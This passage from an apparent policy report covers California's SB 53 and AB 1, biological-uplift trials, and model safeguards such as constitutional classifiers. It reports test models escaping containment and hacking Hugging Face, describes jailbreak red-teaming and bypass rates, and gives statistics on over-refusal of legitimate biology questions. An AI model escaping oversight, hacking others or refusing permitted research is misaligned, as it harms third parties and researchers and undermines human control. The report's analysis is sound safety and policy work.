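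The label still matters because the tier determines which mitigations OpenAI must apply. If a system card rates a model's biological ability under one scheme but the binding promises are tied to another, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI kept them. OpenAI may also have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, in which case the dispute would be about whether it had promised to publish them.

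The possible penalty is small for a company of this size. Three violations would cost it at most $3 million. The law does not explain how to count violations, and if each of the four missing tiers counted separately for each of the three models, the maximum would be $12 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so the Midas Project can do little more than publish its complaint.

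The case also gives other companies a reason to make vaguer promises. OpenAI exposed itself to the accusation by promising numbered tiers. A company that had promised only to "consider biological risks as appropriate" would have been much harder to accuse.

In November the Attorney General sued OpenAI. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk. Public nuisance is an old legal doctrine independent of SB 53, and it could cover conduct that no company's framework mentions.

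Accounts also differ on who at OpenAI does the assessing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. Either account is compatible with SB 53, which does not require a company to keep any particular team.

### What the state finds out

Three state bodies share the work under SB 53. The Attorney General enforces the law. The Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with disasters such as fires and earthquakes, receives the reports. It must set up a channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents and, from January 2027, publish a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about the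 incidents it has reviewed.

The office also receives large developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These could be the most useful documents the state gets on biological risk, because a company may use a model in its own laboratories for months before releasing it, possibly without the filters that customers get. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the summaries are confidential, and SB 53 gives the office no power to reject one. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that they could become a formality, since companies must file them every quarter even when nothing has changed. That worry is fair, but a company may propose a different schedule and can still be held to a filing that reports no change.

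The first real test of SB 53 was an incident unrelated to biology. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. The state said the OpenAI incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The theft of a database does not meet the threshold because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

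The same requirement of actual harm probably makes a foiled biological attack unreportable. The July hack makes that reading more plausible, because the state applied the definitions as written instead of stretching them to cover an alarming event. The public knows about the hack because OpenAI chose to announce it. A company that found its model had helped someone start work on a weapon might be less forthcoming, particularly if the police had already dealt with the matter.

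In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. But OpenAI defined the new reportable incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. Under that definition, a developer would not have to report finding that an unreleased model gives excellent guidance on weapons work.

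### Verdicts on the first year

Two long studies of SB 53, both published in the autumn of 2026, endorse its basic design. In *Regulating the Frontier*, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies, with most of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify their claims. The Carnegie Endowment published the other study in November, with Scott Singer as lead writer. The Carnegie group calls the law a critical first step. It wants California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and prepare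 for AI that automates AI research.

California has so far relied on developers' own reports about biological risk more than it has verified them. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) was harsher in January, finding that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intent" where catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. It was written less than two weeks after the law took effect, so it criticizes the law's text rather than how the law has worked in practice. The dispute over OpenAI's tiers suggests that the criticism was slightly too strong, since the published framework gave outsiders something specific to check. But they could check it only because the omission was visible from outside, and they could not have detected a badly run virology trial that way.

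Independent expertise is also scarce, and the people who have it move between employers. One contributor to the Carnegie study now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at OpenAI, and a third, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's Working Group, at Anthropic. These moves don't discredit the study, but a state that wants outside checks on a handful of companies will often hire from the same small group of experts as those companies.

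### The November recommendations

Newsom changed his position after the summer's hacks. On 18 September 2026, he ordered state agencies to propose ways to require outside evaluation of models and independent verification of companies' frameworks. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) notes that some of these measures were in the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. He had just signed two laws on outside auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires an AI company to use one.

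The agencies reported in November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main proposals:

- The state, not the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI developers.
- Companies would undergo independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and have verified procedures for shutting a model down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.
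- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

The proposal on baseline standards would change the most for biology, because companies could no longer choose their own thresholds. It would also revive Lofgren's 2024 objection, since state officials would have to decide which test to use and what result is too high. They would be better equipped to decide than in 2024 because they could draw on several years of company tests. The state could also start by requiring only that every developer run a comparison with and without the model, and set a threshold later.

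Testing a model during training matters less for biological misuse than for the risk that the model escapes, since the public cannot use an unreleased model. It still has some value because employees can use the model, thieves can steal it, and a company that finds a dangerous ability early has more time to build safeguards before the planned release.

Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

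### AB 1, the ASSURE Act

On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes "embedded evaluators", whom the state would assign to oversee large developers. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the bill as SB 53 with evaluators, real enforcement and a compute threshold one-tenth as high.

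| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk | As the company's framework provides | Before internal use and before release |
| Outside check | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state |
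| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Emergency orders | None | The Office of Emergency Services may suspend a model's training, use or release |

At the earlier examples' price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, training a model to the new threshold would cost about $10 million. Most companies that can afford this would not be large developers, so the strongest duties would not apply to them. But the fictional company could skip its trial because its revenue was only $400 million, and AB 1 would count research spending instead of revenue. If the company spent the $150 million on training within a year, it would be a large developer and have an evaluator on the premises.

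AB 1 adds little specific to biology. It builds on SB 53 and its list of catastrophic risks, so the new duty to assess a model before using or releasing it should also cover biological weapons. The changes that Bauer-Kahan and Mowshowitz emphasize concern loss of control and recursive self-improvement, which the bill would treat as a separate catastrophic risk. According to Bauer-Kahan's summary, the bill would make incidents like the summer's hacks reportable, but the summary does not mention foiled weapons attacks. If the legislature wants those reported too, it should include them in the definition of a reportable incident, because the state has shown that it will read the definition literally.

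An embedded evaluator could still improve biological screening considerably. The evaluator could examine the model without its safeguards, read the plans that trial participants wrote, and find out whether the company ran several trials and published only the one with the mildest result. The evaluator could also read redacted evidence that the public should not see. Because the state would assign the evaluator, a company could not choose a lenient one, as it could have under SB 1047.

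### Objections

Evaluators would need to know biology or consult people who do, because judging the quality of a virology trial takes a specialist. Legislators were already worried in 2025 about a shortage of qualified auditors. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, writes that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits. They may learn from Illinois, whose 2026 law already requires annual independent compliance audits of large developers, according to KPMG (2026).

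More people would also see detailed weapons plans, and any of them might leak the plans or lose a laptop containing them. The risk seems manageable for a few vetted specialists at a few companies, and the companies already take it with their own contractors. But AB 1 would need careful rules about what evaluators could copy or pass on to the state.

A company might also treat the evaluator's presence as approval. If a model passed review and later helped someone carry out an attack, its developer would cite the review in court. This is a reason to define the evaluator's role as checking and reporting, so that the company stays responsible for the release.

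Congress could override some of these state rules. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would create a federal framework and override state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. Nobody has formally introduced it. The draft would override AB 1's rules on training and internal use, which are plainly about development. Its effect on SB 53 is harder to predict, because a duty to publish a report at release is arguably a rule about selling a product rather than developing one.

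OpenAI argued in 2024 that federal agencies have the expertise on weapons, which is still a decent argument for federal rules on biology. But the federal government has not yet required companies to run biological tests, and it has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. If Congress passed the draft early in 2027 without requiring those tests, the ban on state rules would last until early 2030. Esvelt forecast in August 2024 that models might become dangerous between August 2026 and August 2029, before the ban would end.

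## Experiments on whether AI helps people do dangerous biology

Esvelt's August 2024 forecast was one biologist's judgment. Trials that compare people with and without a chatbot come closest to testing the risk that the California bills address. SB 1047 would have required a developer to decide whether its model was "reasonably capable" of materially enabling mass casualties, and SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it assesses much the same risk.

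Nobody can directly measure how much AI raises the risk of a biological attack, because real attacks are too rare. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, cite a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years involved a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. Researchers therefore use stand-ins such as exam questions, written plans and harmless laboratory work.

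### Two trials from January 2024

Two studies appeared in the weeks before Wiener introduced SB 1047. In the first, Mouton and his colleagues at RAND, a research institute, had 12 teams of three researchers play attackers planning a biological attack in one of four scenarios. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

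The internet-only plans averaged 3.52 and the AI-assisted plans 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans gave an attacker a sound basis for an attack.

The main weakness was that the teams differed so much. Mouton and colleagues also ran three extra teams, one of which scored 5.24, the highest of all, although its plan skipped a round of expert discussion that lowered the other scores. Its members were skilled at getting around chatbots' refusals, but their success on the biology came mostly from reading the scientific literature carefully. When results depend that much on who is on the team, a study of 12 teams can easily miss a moderate effect of the model. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so the exercise partly measured its refusals.

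The second study was OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive.

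The experts seem to have gained more than the students, but they used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the public one. We can't tell from this trial how much of the difference came from expertise and how much from the refusals.

Critics objected to the statistics. When a study makes many comparisons, some will look significant by luck, so OpenAI applied a stricter cut-off to each one. It acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, added that the same differences in score could have reached significance with more participants. He also noted that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, however good they were.

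The stricter cut-off is normal in research, where researchers usually worry about false alarms. But OpenAI observed that in a test for danger, missing a real effect may be far worse than a false alarm. It also said it did not know how large an increase would be dangerous. Neither study could have settled the argument in Sacramento, because both tested people's writing and used 2023 models.

### Models that outscore virologists

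In 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark about practical problems that virologists run into in the laboratory. A question typically lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the correct ones. Virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except a language model or a colleague. They averaged about 22%. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of them, even though they were answering questions in their own specialties.

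The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it measures knowledge relevant to the risk rather than the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. In the edition used for that report, 172 of the 279 questions include images. A developer that tests only on text therefore covers 107 questions and misses the ones that most resemble showing a chatbot a photograph of a failed experiment.

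Benchmarks used to be most useful for identifying models that were unlikely to help people do dangerous biology. If a model knew less virology than experts, its developer had a decent reason to think it could not help much. That argument stopped working when models overtook experts on most of the biology benchmarks, according to a senior author on the Active Site laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026). A low score is still reassuring if the testers tried hard to get a high one, but a high score doesn't establish whether a person could put the model's knowledge to use.

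Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 addressed that question more directly by scoring people's plans for acquiring a weapon. The plans averaged 25% without the model and 63% with it, by far the largest effect in any of the planning trials. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier trials of this kind for having samples as small as 8 to 10 people and usually testing only one model at a time. A very large effect can show up in a small group, but two or three unusually able participants can also sway the result.

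### Beginners at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI and SecureBio, tested beginners on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The researchers randomly assigned another 47 people, who had scientific training and some programming experience, to work with or without AI, typically on one long coding task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

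The study's headline figure, a fourfold gain in accuracy, is an odds ratio of 4.16, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer with and without AI. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the beginners scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, outscoring the virologists.

AI did not improve beginners' scores on one of the eight sets, a demanding virology design problem. They scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the AI had little to add because both groups had received the scientific paper describing the underlying method. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result less reliable than the others.

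The written results rest on only ten people, regardless of how many questions each answered. The models also often scored higher alone than beginners did with AI help. On a benchmark called LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% by itself, while beginners using AI scored 42.2%. Many participants would have done better by copying the model's answers, so the trial measured, to a considerable extent, how well models do on biology exams.

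### Beginners in a laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the trial by Hong and colleagues in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 beginners to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants came in for 39 four-hour sessions and received goals but no instructions. The people who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI. The available models included o3, which had outscored 94% of the virologists.

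Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core sequence. The smaller results looked better for AI:

- People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.
- A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, which was a statistically significant difference.
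- When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result they had registered in advance. The low completion rate is also the trial's main weakness. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%, which was also far too high.

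### Amazon's trial of attack plans

The largest of these trials, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), tested an unreleased model with 527 participants across all four kinds of CBRN weapon. The biology portion had 139 participants, each with at least one college course in a relevant life science but no degree in the field. They wrote plans for a fictional lone attacker with $7,500; 49 had the model from the start, and 90 had a search engine. The next day, 45 of the search-engine group revised their plans with the model's help.

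Specialists who did not know which plans had involved AI scored every stage. Gupta and colleagues had defined "material uplift" beforehand as an improvement on at least one measure that was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, equalled at least 10% of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon then added safeguards, repeated the test and found that the model no longer exceeded the limits.

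Fixing the rule in advance is a strength, because the company could not change it after seeing the results. But the rule makes uplift hard to find. The model's effects on new and revised plans sometimes went in opposite directions. A model could therefore help people write plans from scratch and still pass because it did not help them revise, even though an attacker needs only one kind of help.

The specialists judged the model's instruction to be at least expert-level in 19% of the AI-assisted biological plans. Their lowest average estimate of the chance that such a plan would cause mass casualties was 2.6%. This figure is a guess, since nobody carried out the plans.

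### Why the results disagree

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts the laboratory trial with the computer-based one and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work, probably because physical work requires tacit skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because beginners need to see what healthy cells look like.

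However, tacit skill explains less than it first seemed to. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They examined a task in which participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a set of 17 before assembling them by hand. Choosing the fragments requires only a computer, so AI should have been good at it.

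In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group requested the correct fragments and only 12 of them succeeded (21%), which suggested that beginners knew what to do but lacked the skill to do it. But many of them had also requested extra fragments and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 who used both the right fragments and a workable method in their last attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the manual part was about 41%.

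That figure may overstate how well beginners in general would do, because the people who chose correctly were probably more able than the rest. Still, models frequently gave wrong advice in the transcripts, and a better model could remove that obstacle without improving anyone's hands-on lab skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes.

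Participants may also have used the models poorly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Specialists write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. During the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. But participants who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells, which weakens the case that poor use explains the results.

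The stand-in tasks also leave out parts of the real work. Hong and colleagues split the laboratory work into separate tasks, and Anthropic's trial covered acquisition only on paper. If AI helps most with joining the stages together, neither trial would have measured that help.

Finally, laboratory trials are slow. Companies released four new frontier models while the participants were working, according to METR, and the results came out six months after the last session. A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. By the time laboratory results come out, developers have already replaced the models tested.

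### How a small trial misses a real effect

Suppose the fictional company from the earlier examples moves its 200 beginners, in two groups of 100, from planning to laboratory work. The model doubles a beginner's chance of success from 5% to 10%, but the company doesn't know this.

1. On average, 5 people succeed without the model and 10 succeed with it, a gap of 5 percentage points.
2. Luck moves the gap up or down. Its typical size, the standard error, is √(0.05 × 0.95/100 + 0.10 × 0.90/100), or about 3.7 points.
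3. By the usual standard, the company can call the gap statistically significant only if it is larger than about 1.96 standard errors, or 7.3 points.
4. The true gap is 5 points, so luck has to add another 2.3. That happens about 27% of the time.

The company would therefore miss a genuine doubling nearly three times out of four. The same approximation gives these results for other cases:

| Success without the model | Success with it | People in each group | Chance of a significant result |
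|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 100 | 95% |
| 5% | 15% | 100 | 67% |
| 5% | 10% | 100 | 27% |
| 5% | 10% | 435 | 80% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 7,800 | 80% |

The first row is the company's original trial of written plans, which easily detected a threefold increase. The last row is also a threefold increase, but successes are so rare that detecting it reliably would take 15,600 participants. Fewer beginners succeed at tasks that are closer to building a weapon, so trials of those tasks need far more participants to detect the same relative change.

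The study by Hong and colleagues roughly matches the third row of the table. They calculated afterwards that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

### Whether the null result is reassuring

In the essay for METR, the trial's co-author writes that the laboratory result surprised most specialists and forecasters and led several to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. But he warns that trials may underestimate what a model can do in the real world, for instance because people take time to learn how to use it.

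Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on beginners' clumsiness at all, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, a task the trial's researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. However, the later tasks proved much harder than expected, which gives some support to the opposing view.

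The results suggest that AI in mid-2025 did not give ordinary beginners an enormous advantage in the laboratory. The main comparison is consistent with any effect from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. It would almost certainly have revealed a tenfold increase, but calling the result "no uplift" is misleading because it could easily have missed a doubling.

Whether a doubling of laboratory success would matter depends on how much that success contributes to real attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. On that view, an effect too small for Hong and colleagues to detect would less than double the risk. But the forecasters were guessing, and they had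 badly overestimated the success rates in the actual trial.

A related dispute is whether a high benchmark score is reason enough to treat a model as dangerous. The case against is strong because participants in the laboratory trial had the same model that outscored the virologists, and it did not measurably help them finish. Safeguards also sometimes block honest scientists. On the other side, Zhang and colleagues want developers either to show that their models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to add much stronger protections before wide release.

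Whether outscoring experts is enough evidence to restrict a model should depend on the restriction. It is enough to justify filters on a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can relax them if later trials are reassuring. It is weaker grounds for refusing to release a model at all. The choice is harder for an open-weight model, because the company cannot take back the release. METR suggests letting developers release models between periodic trials, but only if the decision can be reversed.

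### Reasonable care when the tests are weak

SB 1047 would have required an assessment before every release, and no company could run an eight-week laboratory trial each time. The bill's standard of reasonable care could still have required more than a benchmark. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than 2% of the $100 million in computing that would have made a model subject to the bill. METR's essay describes skilled staff as the greater obstacle, since a team of four worked on the trial for over a year. It proposes in-depth trials about twice a year, possibly with pooled funding from the companies, to check whether the quicker tests are still informative.

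A careful developer could therefore have run benchmarks on each model, consulted the latest shared trial, and added safeguards if the combined results did not rule out serious help. A developer that relied on benchmarks alone after its models had outperformed the experts would have been harder to defend, though a court comparing it with its rivals might still have excused it. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of developers' model reports that found none met a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests.

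Because the tests are weak, companies have room under SB 53 to choose a convenient one. Suppose the fictional company finds that 5 of 100 beginners succeed without its model and 7 of 100 succeed with it. The 95% confidence interval for the model's effect runs from a decrease of about 5 percentage points to an increase of about 9. If the company promised in its framework to add safeguards when a trial shows a statistically significant increase, it can release the model without them. If it instead promised to add safeguards unless a trial rules out an increase of 5 points, it would have to add them based on the same data.

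A company could promise to add filters if a trial finds that its model significantly increases people's ability to do dangerous biology, or promise to add them unless a trial rules out such an increase. Either promise would comply with SB 53, and under either the company could truthfully say of its trial, "we found no significant uplift." The first promise gives the company a reason to run a small trial, which seldom finds anything, while the second gives it a reason to run a large one, since only a large trial can rule out an increase. A company could reasonably object that the second promise would burden many harmless models with filters. The strength of that objection depends partly on how much the filters interfere with legitimate research.

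Outsiders can spot the difference only if the company publishes the details. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers use "uplift" in conflicting senses and should name the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. A summary under SB 53 should include these details, the number of participants and the confidence interval. None of this would help an attacker, so a company would have little justification for redacting it.

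## Whether safeguards in the model prevent misuse

A developer whose model might help someone build a biological weapon can still release it with safeguards, which SB 53 lets each company choose. Companies use five main kinds, most of which stop working once anyone can download the model.

| Measure | How it works | Main cost | Effect on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Fine-tuning teaches the model to decline dangerous requests | Some harmless requests refused | Users can train the refusals away |
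| Classifiers | Separate software reads questions and answers and blocks dangerous ones | Extra computing, and some harmless requests blocked | Users can leave the software out |
| Data filtering | The developer removes hazardous material before training | The model knows less about nearby biology | Resists a good deal of further training, in tests on small models |
| Account monitoring | Staff and software review an account's activity over time | Staff time and users' privacy | None, because the developer sees nothing |
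| Verified access | Vetted biologists face fewer restrictions | Vetting, and delay for the researchers | None, because everyone has full access |

Trained refusals add almost no computation, but they are weak against a determined user. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Claude model with no other protection refused only 14% of attempts designed to get past its training.

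### How classifiers work

Adding classifiers raised that figure above 95%. Each classifier is itself a language model, usually smaller than the one it guards. Anthropic builds its classifiers in four steps:

1. It writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The list might permit explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.
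2. A language model writes example questions and answers for each category. Software then translates and rewords them to make the set more varied.
3. Anthropic trains one classifier to judge questions and another to judge answers.
4. The second classifier scores each answer while the main model is writing it, and cuts the answer off if the score gets too high.

The 95% figure comes from a version that blocked information on chemical weapons, so it is only indirect evidence about biology. That version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computing power to produce answers.

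Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to extract answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons from an earlier prototype, with prizes of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, although some people extracted harmful information. The prototype also refused many more harmless requests than later versions did, so the strong result against human attackers and the low refusal rate come from different systems.

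Anthropic counted answers to a whole set of questions because it was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which are ways of asking that get past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. A beginner trying to make a weapon would need help many times and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally wouldn't help much. Focusing on universal jailbreaks therefore makes sense for novices, but less sense for a trained virologist, who may need the answer to only one difficult question.

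### The 2026 classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares Anthropic's older classifier design with three newer ones, which judge the question and answer together. Two of the newer designs save money by running an inexpensive check on all traffic and a fuller check only on suspicious conversations. In the production version, the first check applies a simple formula to numbers the main model has already computed while writing, so it adds almost no cost. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the fuller check.

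| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious bypasses per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer judged together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check, then fuller check | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A bypass counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

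The production version uses almost 30 times less computing than the older design. Cunningham and colleagues report a fortyfold reduction, but that is relative to the most computationally demanding design in their table. Refusals fell less than their headline comparison suggests. They contrast 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but the older design's refusal rate was only 0.073% in their own comparison.

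The gain in security is also uncertain. Testers found one serious bypass of the production version in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have found three or four on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

Outsiders have bypassed safeguards on leading models, including earlier versions of these classifiers, but a bypass can make the model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two bypass techniques on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. They warned that attackers could probably find techniques that reduce its performance less.

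### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers in May 2025, before it knew whether the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that testing takes longer as a model gets closer to a dangerous threshold. Some outside testers had also reported that Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. Anthropic chose not to delay the release until it was sure, and kept the option of removing the safeguards if later tests showed the model didn't need them.

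At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. They targeted long projects that require repeated help, not single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic backed them up with slower software that reviewed conversations afterwards, rewards for people who reported universal jailbreaks, and outside firms that watched black markets for jailbreaks. It expected to fix newly discovered weaknesses within days or weeks.

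The black markets may let beginners use jailbreaks that they lack the skill to find. The one serious bypass of the 2026 production version took its discoverer 30 hours, which a beginner could save by buying it. Protection against beginners therefore depends partly on how quickly the company finds and blocks each bypass.

Anthropic also had to stop people from stealing the model, because a thief could run it without the classifiers. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, these limits give staff time to notice a theft.

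### What over-blocking costs biologists

A classifier with an overall refusal rate of 0.05% can still block a large share of biologists' requests, because most people never ask a chatbot about virology. Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests come from biologists whose work is close to the forbidden subjects. A classifier that blocked half of those requests and nothing else would have an overall refusal rate of 0.05%.

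*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that measures both kinds of error. Specialists with PhDs wrote 542 questions: 249 on the most dangerous subjects, 149 on risky but legitimate research that verified scientists should be able to discuss, and 144 that a model should answer for any user. Some questions in the last group are deliberately close to the boundary, so the group's refusal rate overstates how often a typical biologist would be refused.

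SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports how two leading models performed in the autumn of 2026. On 29 October, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous questions but answered only 37.3% of the harmless ones. A week later it answered 56.7% of the harmless questions and still refused almost all the hazardous ones. Some of the earlier blocking had therefore added no safety measurable on the benchmark.

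Grok 4.7 refused fewer questions of both kinds than Opus 5.5. It answered 97% to 99% of the harmless questions, but its refusals of hazardous ones fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% a month later. On the benchmark, Opus 5.5 in November answered about 4 hazardous questions and refused about 62 harmless ones, while Grok 4.7 answered about 80 hazardous questions and refused only a handful of harmless ones. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the Beam model refused only 62.9% of the most dangerous questions and still ranked second in the report's comparison.

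These scores show how models respond to direct questions, which are easier for safeguards to handle than deliberate attempts to get around them. They also show that protection can change after release. A company that loosens a filter on its own servers has probably not modified the model itself, so SB 53 may not require it to disclose the change unless it has committed to doing so in its framework.

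Filters that are too strict can block legitimate researchers. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how a soap-like compound helps remove human DNA from patients' samples, a step in diagnosing infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor and four open-weight models answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, scored the best open-weight answers at 85%. This is only one question, but it shows how easily a blocked researcher or an attacker can switch to a model without such filters.

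*RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 models on biological research questions, calls it an open question whether strict filters prevent meaningful uplift or mainly obstruct research. Amazon's trial of attack plans comes closest to an answer, but its safeguards removed uplift in radiological plans, not biological ones.

### Verifying users and watching accounts

A company can reduce over-blocking by finding out who is asking. Marshall and colleagues propose refusing the most dangerous questions from nearly everyone, answering moderately dangerous questions for verified researchers, and answering harmless ones for all users. Anthropic already exempts vetted organizations from some classifier blocks but continues to monitor those organizations.

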